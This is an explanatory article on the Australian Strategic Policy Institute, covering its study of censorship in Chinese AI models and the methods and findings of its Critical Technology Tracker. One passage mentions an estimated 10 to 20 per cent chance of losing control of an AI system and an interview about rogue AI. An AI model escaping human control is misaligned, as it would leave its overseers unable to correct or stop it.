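# The Australian Strategic Policy Institute: its Critical Technology Tracker and its work on AI and cyber security

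## What ASPI is and what it does on AI and cyber security

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is a defence and security think tank in Canberra. John Howard's government founded it in 2001 to give ministers strategic advice from outside their own departments. The Australian government wholly owns it as a company limited by guarantee, which has no share capital. The Minister for Defence appoints its governing council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition.

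ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) lists three purposes in the institute's charter: offering the government an alternative source of advice on major strategic and defence questions, helping to inform public debate, and developing Australian specialists in the field. The government owns ASPI, but the institute is meant to operate independently of it.

In June 2025 ASPI had 66 staff, including 50 in Canberra and six in Washington. Over the preceding year it produced 34 reports and published 995 articles on The Strategist, its daily commentary site. It also maintains public datasets. The best known abroad is the Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their highly cited research. ASPI's eight visiting fellows in 2024–25 included secondees from the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, and from the Japanese and French defence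 ministries.

ASPI's analysts publish under their own names. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a long study of Chinese AI and human rights, carries the institute's usual notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not a formal position of ASPI or the Australian government. So when a news story reports what "ASPI says" about AI, it is usually reporting what a few of its analysts have written.

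### From a cyber centre to an AI program

ASPI first housed its technology research in its International Cyber Policy Centre. The centre took up AI early, starting with questions about China. In one paper for the centre, Elsa Kania, an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, examined how China was obtaining AI talent and dual-use (civilian and military) technology from Australia and the United States. According to the summary in Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training*, she found that China's progress was closely entangled with both countries, but that the United States was still the main centre for top AI talent.

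By the time of its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), ASPI was running this work as its Cyber, Technology and Security Program. According to ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025), the program covers foreign interference, information operations and disinformation as well as cyber security and critical technologies. Much of what ASPI classes as "cyber" therefore concerns which state controls a technology or a flow of information, and who becomes dependent on it.

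The China Defence Universities Tracker, a typical ASPI product, is a public database that rates Chinese universities and research institutes by how closely they work with the country's military and security agencies. Foreign universities can use it to check a prospective partner before agreeing to a joint project. ASPI has since launched a major expansion of the tracker, which it announced on The Strategist's *Bethany Allen* page. Allen, who heads ASPI's China investigations, has reported on similar concerns, for instance a British university's joint campus in China and its links with entities under British, US and EU sanctions for supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

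ASPI also runs the Sydney Dialogue, a conference where policymakers and experts discuss critical, emerging and cyber technologies. It met in September 2024 and December 2025.

ASPI had no program dedicated to AI until mid-2026. Hollingworth (2026) reported the launch on 31 July in *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges*. The Artificial Intelligence and Security Program is to study geopolitical competition over AI, governance and international standards, AI-enabled cyber threats, the resilience of infrastructure and supply chains, and the use of AI in defence. David Wroe heads the program and also convenes the Sydney Dialogue. According to ASPI's *David Wroe* profile, he spent nearly two decades in journalism, much of it as a national security correspondent, and then three years as media adviser and speechwriter to Marise Payne when she was foreign minister.

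By October 2026, ASPI's website listed a China and AI Policy Centre under the new program. At least one ASPI analyst now covers China's AI industry full time, after two years covering it at China Media Project, and introduced a newsletter on the subject in *AI Under Heaven—01*.

### Chinese models and political censorship

The fullest example of ASPI's AI research is *The party's AI*, which eight authors published in December 2025 with a grant from the Human Rights Foundation. It examines how the Chinese Communist Party used new AI systems between 2023 and 2025 to control people at home and, in some cases, abroad. It focuses mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

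The paper begins with China's rules for generative AI. A national standard issued in 2025 requires companies offering generative AI in China to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test each model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and less than 5 per cent of harmless ones. A companion set of test questions, from a laboratory at Fudan University and a state standards institute, classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

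Ryan and colleagues conclude from this that "AI safety" in China means political control. That is hard to dispute for the largest group of risks in the standard, which covers ideology, but it goes too far as a description of the whole standard. The same 31 categories include privacy, discrimination, terrorism and commercial wrongdoing, all of which a Western regulator would recognise. Translation also accounts for some of the contrast, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and appears in the official terms for both AI safety and national security.

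The original part of the study is an experiment with images. Earlier researchers had shown that Chinese models censor text, but few had looked at images, and the regulations do not specify what a model should do when a user shows it an existing photograph. The ASPI team assembled about 200 images. Most depicted twelve topics likely to trigger censorship, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing suppresses. The rest were controls. The team showed the images to four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie, Zhipu's GLM and a small DeepSeek model) and, for comparison, to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked each model to describe the image and explain its likely context or significance. It made the request in English, in the Simplified characters of mainland China and in the Traditional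 characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and ran every test three times.

The most informative test ran the same model through different hosts. Through Alibaba's international cloud service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images. Through an American host, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in Traditional Chinese. On its maker's service, GLM returned blanks for every image of party leaders or Uyghur protests, with "sensitive" as the stated reason for stopping, but it answered nearly everything through an American host. The blanks therefore came from a filter that GLM's maker had added outside the model. Qwen still refused some prompts on the American host, which suggests that those refusals come from the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour.

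Qwen answered only 85 per cent of the control prompts through Alibaba's service, but all of them through the American host. The control group consisted mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' demonstrations of 2020. Alibaba's filter seems to flag crowds with placards regardless of where they are.

When the Chinese models did reply, they tended to leave things out. Their replies about the Tiananmen pictures consistently omitted "crackdown", "reform" and even "Beijing", words that ChatGPT and Gemini were more likely to use. The language of the prompt could matter as much as the model. When prompted in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the group's persecution. When prompted in Simplified Chinese, it gave the government's position and warned the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of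 cults".

The refusal rates are the strongest of these findings, because the change of host comes close to a controlled experiment. The word counts are suggestive, though not every keyword applied to every picture. The weakest measure is "semantic distance". The team converted each reply into a point in a mathematical space, measured how far apart two replies lay, from 0 for near-identical to 1 for no overlap, and then subtracted the distances found for the control images. Qwen's Chinese and English accounts of a chart of infant mortality during the Great Leap Forward scored only 0.08 apart, even though the Chinese one focused on famine and medical shortages while the English one blamed government policy and mentioned millions killed. The measure will therefore miss a lot of political framing, as the team acknowledges.

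They are also open about the limits of the DeepSeek result: the model is much smaller than the others, and they could not tell whether it was withholding context or simply lacked it. Another choice deserves more attention than they give it. They sent each model a background instruction stating its name and developer, and they note that this encouraged replies reflecting regulatory compliance. Someone using the bare model without such an instruction might see less censorship than ASPI did. (A company's own app would normally supply an instruction of some kind, so the effect on ordinary users is uncertain.)

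The remaining chapters rest on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. Ryan and colleagues describe AI at every stage of criminal justice, from policing to prisons, and pressure on courts to use it even for recommending sentences. They found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller firms, so China's rules have created a market for cheap compliance tools. Machines do much of the censorship, but companies still need people for political and cultural judgement, as more than 100 advertisements for content reviewers showed. The state is also paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, explicitly to monitor what people say in them. Commercial developers see little profit in these languages.

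A chapter on fishing is less convincing. Chinese fleets use AI forecasts to find fish, and a state-owned company reported that one such system raised its tuna catch in the Atlantic by 13.8 per cent per vessel. The study links this to violations of coastal communities' economic rights. But the figures for larger catches come from the developers and operators, and the only vessel the study connects to a specific incident, in Vanuatu in 2024, had broken a rule on recording the weight of its catch. The evidence establishes that the company fishes with AI and that one of its boats kept poor records, but not how much additional harm the software does.

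Their recommendations are mostly about disclosure. Governments could refuse to buy models that conceal political or historical censorship, and could require companies to attach a reason code to each refusal, so that users can tell whether the reason is legal, political or safety-related. Researchers who test models would get legal protection, and vendors of "public-opinion management" software with links to the Chinese state would be excluded. Applied evenly, the disclosure rules would also affect American companies, since ChatGPT moderated its answers on sensitive images too. Ryan and colleagues concede that Western moderation may sometimes reflect corporate caution.

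ASPI's researchers want public money to favour models whose weights outsiders can inspect, yet they warn that China's release of weights makes it cheaper for Chinese firms to build censorship and surveillance tools. Their own experiment is a fair argument for openness, since the team could separate the filter from the model because other companies were able to host GLM and Qwen.

### A contest between states, or a safety problem

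ASPI's writers on China mostly treat AI as a question of political power. Fergus Ryan, the lead author of *The party's AI*, made this argument most strongly in March 2026, in Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. "Engineer" implies intent, and the evidence for intent in *The party's AI* is uneven. It is good for the written rules and for the filters that Alibaba and Zhipu run, but weaker for habits that a model may have picked up from its training data, such as DeepSeek's tendency to answer in Simplified characters when the question was in Traditional ones. *The party's AI* itself treats a skew in the data as the likelier explanation for that tendency.

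ASPI's China analysts favour more regulation of AI than a reader might expect from a defence think tank. Ryan, Allen and their co-author Nathan Attrill argued in The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) that the usual Silicon Valley definition of safety, under which a chatbot should not encourage crime or self-harm, omits abuse by governments. They warned that companies in open societies could go the same way as those in China if left to the profit motive, and said democracies should resist AI firms that demand light regulation in the name of competitiveness. *The party's AI* similarly criticises Washington, arguing that the second Trump administration has turned "AI safety" into a matter of ideological neutrality and strategic advantage.

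ASPI has pressed the case for Australian AI capability since at least 2022, when it produced a joint report with the Australian Institute for Machine Learning. According to the University of Adelaide's *Tech and defence experts call to build ‘AI Australia’* (2022), the report warned that Australia would fall behind unless it built up its own research and innovation. The Strategist's *As China’s AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* makes the argument more forcefully. It cites OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had used its models without permission, the indictment of a former Google engineer over stolen trade secrets, and a reported 150 per cent rise in Chinese-backed cyber espionage in 2024. It then attributes China's lead over Australia in ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker to such methods. The Tracker does not support that conclusion, because it counts highly cited research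 papers, and a count of papers cannot show whether theft, public funding or a large supply of good scientists put China ahead.

ASPI gives less attention to frontier-model risk, the danger that the most capable general-purpose systems might escape human control or help someone cause mass harm. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* gives a subjective estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years. It blames both the laboratories' haste and ignorance of what would follow if they built the general intelligence they are aiming for. The article treats this as a risk to be compared with others in a national risk assessment. Australia does not have one, so the article uses Britain's for comparison. The Strategist also takes contributions from outside ASPI, so its articles show what the institute will publish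 but not always what its staff believe. Before the December 2025 Sydney Dialogue, ASPI also interviewed Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, about rogue AI and the fears that one country's superintelligence might provoke in its rivals.

These writers disagree mainly about what to make of the race with China. Those who want an Australian industry see it as a reason to invest. Allen, Attrill and Ryan think companies may use talk of competitiveness as an excuse to escape rules that democracies need. The article on loss of control gives the race between the United States and China as one reason to take that danger seriously. A government could fund domestic AI and regulate it at the same time, but it would have to choose between the two aims when a safety rule slowed its own developers down. The new AI program could examine that choice. The agenda that Hollingworth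 reported lists "safe, secure and responsible development" as a general aim. Its specific topics are competition, standards, cyber threats, infrastructure and defence, and loss of control is not listed separately.

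## How the Critical Technology Tracker measures research

For each technology in the Critical Technology Tracker, ASPI gathers the papers published over five years, selects the most-cited 10%, and ranks countries by their share of that 10%.

### From a list of technologies to a ranking

ASPI launched the Tracker in March 2023 with 44 technologies, drawn largely from a list of critical technologies the Australian government published in August 2022. At first, ASPI kept the government's definitions with small changes. It chose later additions after consulting officials and others in several countries. According to ASPI's *Our Reports*, it added seven technologies relevant to AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, in June 2023, another 13 that September, and ten more in December 2025, for a total of 74.

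The technologies in the Tracker overlap. In ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025), machine learning covers any algorithm that improves from data, and its applications include computer vision, which also has its own entry. The list describes brain-computer interfaces as usually a subset of neuroprosthetics, but gives each its own entry. One paper can therefore count in several technologies, so a lead in 69 technologies represents fewer than 69 independent results. When ASPI removed such duplicates in late 2025, its dataset shrank from more than 9 million papers to 7.7 million, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025).

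ASPI collects papers by writing a search query for each technology. It runs the queries on the Web of Science Core Collection, a commercial database of selected journals and conference proceedings, and excludes book reviews, letters and retracted papers (*Methodology*, 2024). Each query has to find the relevant papers without picking up unrelated ones that use the same term. Small satellites, for instance, are often called microsatellites, but in genetics a microsatellite is a stretch of repeating DNA. For the first edition, ASPI collected 2.2 million papers, from 871 on space launch systems to 526,738 on machine learning (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, 2023).

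ASPI then compares each paper only with others on the same technology from the same year, and classes it as high-impact if its citation count is in the top 10 per cent. Comparing papers from the same year keeps older ones from having an advantage because they have had longer to collect citations. Ties at the cut-off make the high-impact group slightly larger than a tenth (10.8 per cent in the first edition).

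The rule works less well for the newest papers. The March 2026 update covers 2021 to 2025, so papers from late 2025 had only a few months to be cited. For papers that new, the cut-off is probably very low, and one or two citations from close colleagues could put a paper above it. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) allowed more time in *Paper tiger?*, a study of how scientists cite their compatriots. When they traced changes over time, they stopped at papers from 2018 so that each had at least three years to be cited. ASPI plans to wait a little longer next time, adding the papers from 2026 in June 2027, according to the questions and answers on its *Research* page.

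ASPI next divides each high-impact paper equally among its authors, and an author with two institutions splits their part between them. Suppose a paper has four authors: two at a university in Beijing, one at a university in Boston, and one who lists both. Each author receives 0.25 of the paper, so China receives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625, and the United States receives 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The parts add up to one, so a paper with 50 authors counts no more than a paper with two. Credit goes to the country where the institution is located, whatever the author's nationality. An American working in Beijing adds to China's total, and a paper from IBM's Swiss laboratory adds to Switzerland's.

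ASPI adds up these fractions for each country over the five-year window and divides the sum by the world total to get the country's share. It ranks universities, companies and laboratories in the same way. It also publishes the H-index, the largest number *h* for which a country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If different countries lead on the two measures, ASPI considers the race too close to call.

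The Tracker's rankings of institutions depend on what it counts as a single institution. The 2023 edition counted the ten campuses of the University of California as one institution, and the 2024 edition counted them separately. The 2024 edition still counted the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had 116 institutes in the 2023 count, as one. This raises the academy's rank but may reduce the number of Chinese institutions in the top ten, since several of its institutes might have qualified separately.

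The talent-flow measure tracks the countries where researchers took their first degree, did their postgraduate training and now work. ASPI selects researchers who wrote highly cited papers (originally the top 25 per cent, and in some newer charts the top 10 or top 1 per cent) and looks them up in ORCID, a register in which researchers record their own careers. Many have no ORCID record or an incomplete one. In the first edition, Gaida and colleagues had 14,605 complete careers for machine learning but only 30 for space launch systems, which is too few to show much about where researchers in that field move.

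### Technology monopoly risk

ASPI also rates how concentrated research in each technology is in the leading country. Each technology starts at low and must meet both conditions on a line to move up.

| Rating | Leading country's high-impact research, compared with the runner-up's | Leading country's institutions in the world's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 3 times as much | At least 8 |
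| Medium | At least 2 times as much | At least 5 |
| Low | Medium conditions not both met | Medium conditions not both met |

A country with 3.5 times the runner-up's research but only four of the top ten institutions therefore rates low.

Wide-bandgap semiconductors, which withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon and are used in power electronics, show how the thresholds work. In the 2019–2023 window, the leading country had 42.6 per cent of high-impact papers and the runner-up had 17.6 per cent, a ratio of 2.4. The leader also had six of the top ten institutions, and the rating was medium. For 2021–2025, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) puts China's share at 51.7 per cent and the rating at high. A high rating requires the leader to have at least three times the runner-up's share, so the runner-up can have had no more than about 17.2 per cent. If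 the runner-up had still held 17.6 per cent, the ratio would have been 2.94 and the rating would have stayed at medium, however many of the top ten institutions China had.

Ratings this close to a threshold can rise and fall between editions. Advanced radiofrequency communication, which includes 5G, was rated high in 2023. In the 2024 edition, China still had 3.3 times the runner-up's research but only six of the top ten institutions, which made the rating medium. By March 2026 it was high again. ASPI had revised its search terms and its list of institutions in the meantime, so the changes in rating may not reflect changes in the research itself.

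The word "monopoly" is questionable here, because a monopolist controls a supply and can cut off its customers, whereas anyone with access to the journal can read a published paper and build on it. ASPI's argument, made by Gaida and colleagues, is that a country producing ten times as much top research as its nearest rival is more likely to make the breakthrough and then to control its applications. That is plausible where the important knowledge lies in laboratories and trained people and is hard to pick up from a paper. But the rating doesn't measure control. In a snapshot of AUKUS technologies, ASPI (2023) rated undersea wireless communication as a high monopoly risk for China while naming a Saudi university as the field's leading institution.

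Comparing the leader with only the runner-up can also make its lead look more isolated than it is. If China had 45 per cent of the papers in a field and five allied countries had 9 per cent each, China would have a fivefold lead over its nearest competitor but only as much research as the five combined. "Research concentration" would be a more accurate name. ASPI's usual term at least includes the word "risk", but in March 2026 The Strategist dropped that word and called China's lead "monopolistic" in 41 technologies, a description that the two thresholds do not support.

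### Citations from compatriots

The most serious technical objection is that researchers tend to cite people from their own country. If Chinese scientists do this more than others, or have more compatriots to cite them, their papers will reach the top 10 per cent more easily.

Qiu and colleagues examined 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. They found that 57.2 per cent of citations to Chinese articles came from China, while 37.1 per cent of citations to American articles came from the United States. A country that publishes many papers will naturally supply many of its own citations, so they subtracted each country's share of the world's papers and called the remainder "home bias". China's was 42.3 percentage points, India's and Iran's were 23.2 each, and America's was 15.9. After they corrected for this bias, China fell from second to fourth in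 total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reshuffled the citations among some 45 million publications at random, keeping the publication years and the number of citations each paper gave and received, to see how often compatriots would cite one another by chance. Chinese papers still drew more domestic citations than chance predicts, but the excess has been shrinking and is not unusually large beside that of other major countries. (Two of the three work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the Tracker ranks first in 30 technologies.)

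Some of the disagreement comes from the use of different formulas. *Paper tiger?* subtracts the expected share from the actual one, which makes large countries stand out, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one, which favours small countries. If the figures in *Paper tiger?* are divided instead, China's home share is nearly four times its share of the world's papers, and India's is more than seven times. America's is still less than twice, so the choice of formula cannot explain all of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues also match publication years, which allows for how quickly China's output has grown and may explain some of the rest.

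Neither study disputes that more than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China. Deng and colleagues quote figures from a Japanese government institute that show an even wider gap among the most cited tenth of papers, which the Tracker uses. In that group, 62 per cent of citations to Chinese papers are domestic, compared with 24 per cent for American papers. Researchers normally prefer to cite compatriots. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas*, a 2024 study of citation preferences, found this preference in 72 per cent of 98 countries, including all of the 49 most productive. But even a normal preference brings more citations to papers from a country with a very large number of researchers.

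There is also a bias against Chinese papers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that chemists in the United States cited Chinese articles half as often as articles from other countries. The shortfall was still 28 per cent after they controlled for quality. If other fields are similar, Chinese papers receive fewer American citations than they deserve.

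ASPI has acknowledged the problem since the first edition. In its 2024 report, it says that it chose the Core Collection for its strict selection of journals and ignores citations recorded only in the separate Chinese and Russian databases. It also says that scientists in a small field may have good reason to cite people they know. The choice of database probably removes the worst citation padding, but not the general tendency to cite papers from one's own country, because Deng and colleagues also used the Core Collection and still found that over half of the citations to Chinese papers were domestic. A parallel ranking without domestic citations would show how much this matters. Until someone produces one, it is reasonable to trust the tenfold leads and to be wary of narrow ones, such as that in quantum sensors, where the top two countries stood at 24.1 and 23.8 per cent in 2019–2023.

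### Search terms, secrets and products

ASPI does not publish its search terms because, it says, governments or institutions could use them to manipulate later editions. That is a fair concern, but outsiders cannot repeat the count without the terms. Most of the detailed results now require a paid licence, though those for three technologies are open to everyone.

When ASPI revised its search terms in 2024, it roughly halved the number of high-impact papers it counted on photonic sensors, but the leading country's share barely changed, from 42.7 to 45.8 per cent. The first edition reported 12,342 such papers for 2018–2022. With the revised terms, no single year had more than 1,312, so no five-year window could have more than 6,560.

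Results for advanced aircraft engines, a much smaller field, were less stable. China's share rose from 48.5 to 63.1 per cent between the same two editions, although their five-year windows overlap by four years. If each year had the same number of papers, China's share in 2023 would have to be 73 percentage points higher than in 2018 to produce that rise. The new search terms are a much more likely cause. ASPI warns that rankings in small datasets are sensitive to minor variations, though it applies the warning mainly to new technologies in the 2000s.

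The Tracker also misses unpublished research, which ASPI acknowledges includes classified work and research that companies keep to themselves. This probably understates countries whose best work happens inside firms, which matters especially for AI. The database also favours papers in English, which make up 99.97 per cent of the highly cited papers in the 2024 edition. Gaida and colleagues thought that their results might therefore slightly underestimate China, Japan, Germany and France. Nobody has measured whether these gaps cancel out.

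Finally, a country can lead in research on a technology without being able to make reliable products from it. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using the example of jet engines. China led the research by a wide margin, but its manufactured engines reportedly had reliability problems, because building a dependable engine takes different skills from publishing about one. ASPI therefore says the Tracker's purpose is "not to assess the current state of play" but to indicate strategic intent and potential future capability.

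That more modest claim still needs evidence that countries that lead in research go on to develop the technology. ASPI relies on studies showing that patents cite 80 per cent of the papers in the top 0.01 per cent by citations, 60 per cent of those in the top 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent, but almost none in the bottom half. The Tracker, however, uses the top 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of those papers lie outside the top 1 per cent. ASPI explains that a stricter cut would leave too few papers in some technologies. A more serious problem is that a patent can cite papers from any country, so the figures show that good science contributes to invention, but not that the inventions appear in the country that did the science. ASPI is working on adding patents to the Tracker, which would allow a more direct test.

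### Counts that use other methods

Other ways of counting confirm China's rise but put it less far ahead. Qiu and colleagues counted articles in leading journals, regardless of whether each was cited, and found that China's share grew from 1.1 per cent in 2000 to 25.8 per cent in 2021. It reached 45.2 per cent in materials science, 42.5 per cent in computer science and 41.6 per cent in engineering. China was the largest publisher in seven of 20 broad fields and the United States in the other 13. In the top journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, Deng and colleagues found that the United States still ranked first and China second.

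Deng and colleagues also tried to measure originality. They asked whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the older work it drew on, and whether they keep citing it as newer work appears. Chinese papers have been converging with Western ones on the first measure since 2000. They still lag on the second, though the gap is narrowing.

The top-journal count ends in 2021, so China may have gained more fields since then. The choice of subjects probably also explains part of the difference. Clinical medicine is the largest field in the *Paper tiger?* sample, at 17 per cent of the articles, whereas ASPI's list includes much materials science, engineering and computing, the subjects in which China's share of top-journal articles has grown fastest.

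## What the Tracker has found about China and the United States

China led the research in 37 of 44 technologies when ASPI launched the Tracker, and it now leads in 69 of 74. ASPI published the latest figures in The Strategist on 31 March 2026.

| Edition | Papers from | Technologies | China first | United States first | High monopoly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 8 |
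| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 7 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 8 | 33 |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 5 | 41 |

The article does not list the five technologies in which the United States still leads, but the changes ASPI has announced since 2024 imply that they are quantum computing, vaccines and medical countermeasures, atomic clocks, geoengineering and neuroprosthetics (devices that restore lost movement or senses). The American lead in neuroprosthetics looks the safest, because in December 2025 the top seven institutions in the field were all American and no Chinese institution was in the top ten.

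### New leads and new technologies

Most of the rise in China's leads from 37 to 69 comes from technologies that ASPI added to the list later, which account for 27 of them. Among the original 44 technologies, the number China leads rose from 37 to 40 in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. China took the lead from the United States in five: high-performance computing, advanced chip design and fabrication, space launch, small satellites and natural language processing.

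The additions did not tilt the result towards China, however. In the August 2024 results, China led 17 of the 20 technologies that ASPI had added the year before, and it led eight of the ten added in 2025. Those proportions are close to its lead in 37 of the original 44.

Some of the new leads were very narrow. ASPI's 2024 report listed gravitational-force sensors as a new lead for China, which had 20.9 per cent of the high-impact papers to the runner-up's 20.8. The report also listed quantum sensors as a new gain, although Gaida and colleagues had already put China first there in March 2023. ASPI revised its search terms and list of institutions between the two reports, which may explain the discrepancy.

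The change over two decades is much too large for such details to explain. In 2003–2007 the United States led 60 of the 64 technologies on the 2024 list and China led three. Japan led the other one, distributed ledgers, according to TechRadar's *China leads in up to 89% of tech research, study shows*. Bitcoin did not yet exist, so Japan's lead probably rested on a handful of papers. By 2013–2017 China was ahead of the United States in 28 technologies. Its gains came first in advanced materials, starting in the late 2000s, and last in computing and chips. In 2003 American researchers published 35 times as many high-impact papers on chip design and fabrication as Chinese researchers, and China did not overtake the United States in yearly output until about 2020.

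The United States usually dropped from first place to second. Japan fell further. It ranked in the top five countries in 32 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and now ranks there in three of 74.

China's leads have also widened. Eight of the first 44 technologies had a high monopoly-risk rating. Now 41 of 74 do, and China leads in all 41. The eight added to this group in March 2026 were machine learning, advanced data analytics, brain-computer interfaces, advanced robotics, autonomous systems, advanced radiofrequency communication, digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems, updated with live data) and wide-bandgap semiconductors.

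The rating for advanced robotics rose quickly. In 2019–2023 China had 34.5 per cent of the high-impact papers and the United States had 19.7 per cent, a ratio of less than two. Two editions later the rating was high, which means the ratio had reached at least three, even though the two periods share three years. Part of the jump may be due to ASPI refreshing its whole dataset for the December 2025 edition.

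### India, Europe and Australia

India is now among the top five countries in 56 technologies, up from four in 2003–2007, and ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16. But second place can be far behind the leader. *How Leadership & Research Is Driving China's Tech Ascent* (Sahai, 2026) quotes a listing by the journal *Nature* with 59,472 papers for China, 37,995 for the United States and only 3,620 for India. India's research is also scattered. In 2024, only five Indian institutions ranked in the top five in any technology.

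ASPI normally ranks the members of the European Union separately. As a bloc, the EU led four technologies in December 2025. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* lists them as extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), small satellites, geoengineering and gravitational-force sensors. The EU lost its lead in small satellites in March 2026. Among single countries, China leads two of the remaining three and the United States leads geoengineering, so counting the EU as one competitor changes the tally to 67 for China, four for the United States and three for the EU. It would also make some of China's leads look smaller, since the EU ranked second in 30 of 64 technologies in 2024.

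The United Kingdom's results show how unstable the lower places are. It ranked in the top five in 36 technologies in 2024, 48 in December 2025 and 40 in March 2026. The Strategist called the first change "a huge increase" and, less than four months later, described the second as the most significant decline among established research powers. Eight of the 12 top-five places gained in 2025 were in technologies newly added to the Tracker. The other changes are less surprising because the countries are so close together. In advanced robotics, for example, third, fourth and fifth place were within 0.7 percentage points of each other in 2019–2023.

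Australia is in the top five in eight technologies. In December 2025 these included adversarial AI, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The Strategist had earlier described Australia's contribution to that field as limited. A country can make a limited contribution and still rank in the top five, because fifth place often means about 4 per cent of the papers.

### The AI category

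ASPI groups eight technologies under AI, including the design and manufacture of advanced chips. China now leads all eight.

| Technology | 2018–2022 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | China, low risk | China, high risk |
| Advanced data analytics | China, medium | China, high |
| Computer vision | Not yet covered | China, high |
| Generative AI | Not yet covered | China, high |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | China, medium | China, sources differ |
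| Natural language processing | United States, low | China, below high |
| Advanced chip design and fabrication | United States, low | China, below high |
| Adversarial AI | Not yet covered | China, below high |

The Strategist reported that the number of AI technologies with a high rating had doubled to four. Computer vision and generative AI had the rating in December 2025, and machine learning and advanced data analytics joined them in March. But ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot*, a datasheet on AI hardware and accelerators, also gives that field a high rating, based on the same 2021–2025 papers, which would bring the total to five. The difference may be because ASPI updates its data between editions.

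ASPI has published few recent country shares for these fields outside its paid service. In 2018–2022 China had 37 per cent of the high-impact papers on AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, 2.76 times the American share. Its share in advanced data analytics was 33.2 per cent in 2019–2023, according to Computer Weekly's *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research*. In adversarial AI, Australia, Britain and the United States together roughly matched China in 2024.

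Natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots and machine translation, was the last AI field that the United States led. ASPI's 2024 report found that China was already publishing as many high-impact papers a year in the field as the United States. Because the ranking uses five-year totals, the United States stayed narrowly ahead for another edition before China passed it in March 2026.

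### Why the best models are still American

China leads in AI research but does not have the best AI models. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American. The best Chinese models, mostly open-weight (anyone can download and run them), are some months behind. The Lowy Institute's *US-China*, published in November 2026, likewise treats the United States as the leader and describes export controls as one of the key US tools for staying ahead.

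Access to computing power, which those controls limit, is one possible explanation. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, while the research for a highly cited paper may need very few. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, has been barred from selling them to China since 2019. ASPI judged in its 2024 report that such measures had reduced China's ability to make advanced chips and were holding back some of its AI work.

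Despite the export controls, Chinese universities and institutes obtained Nvidia chips through little-known companies, and the chipmaker SMIC produced fairly advanced chips on older equipment by repeating one manufacturing step four times. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that was reportedly cheap to develop, and Nvidia's share price plunged. There is good evidence that the controls have made chips harder to get, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap between Chinese and American models they explain.

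Another explanation is that American strength lies in companies, which build the frontier models and do not have to publish how. The 2024 results support the point about company strength. Google ranked first in the world in natural language processing, Meta seventh and Microsoft eighth. The only companies from outside the United States to make the top 20 in any technology were Toshiba's British division and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Chinese companies ranked much lower. Huawei, the highest-placed Chinese company in advanced radiofrequency communication, ranked 58th, although China produced 30 per cent of that field's high-impact papers in 2023. China's position in the Tracker therefore comes mainly from universities and state institutes. The Tracker covers only what companies publish, so how much the American ones keep to themselves is unknown.

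Figures on where researchers work fit this account. The Strategist reported in December 2025 that the United States employs the largest share of the people who write the top 1 per cent of papers, and that China is second, barely ahead of the EU. These figures, however, cover all 74 technologies and include only researchers with usable career records.

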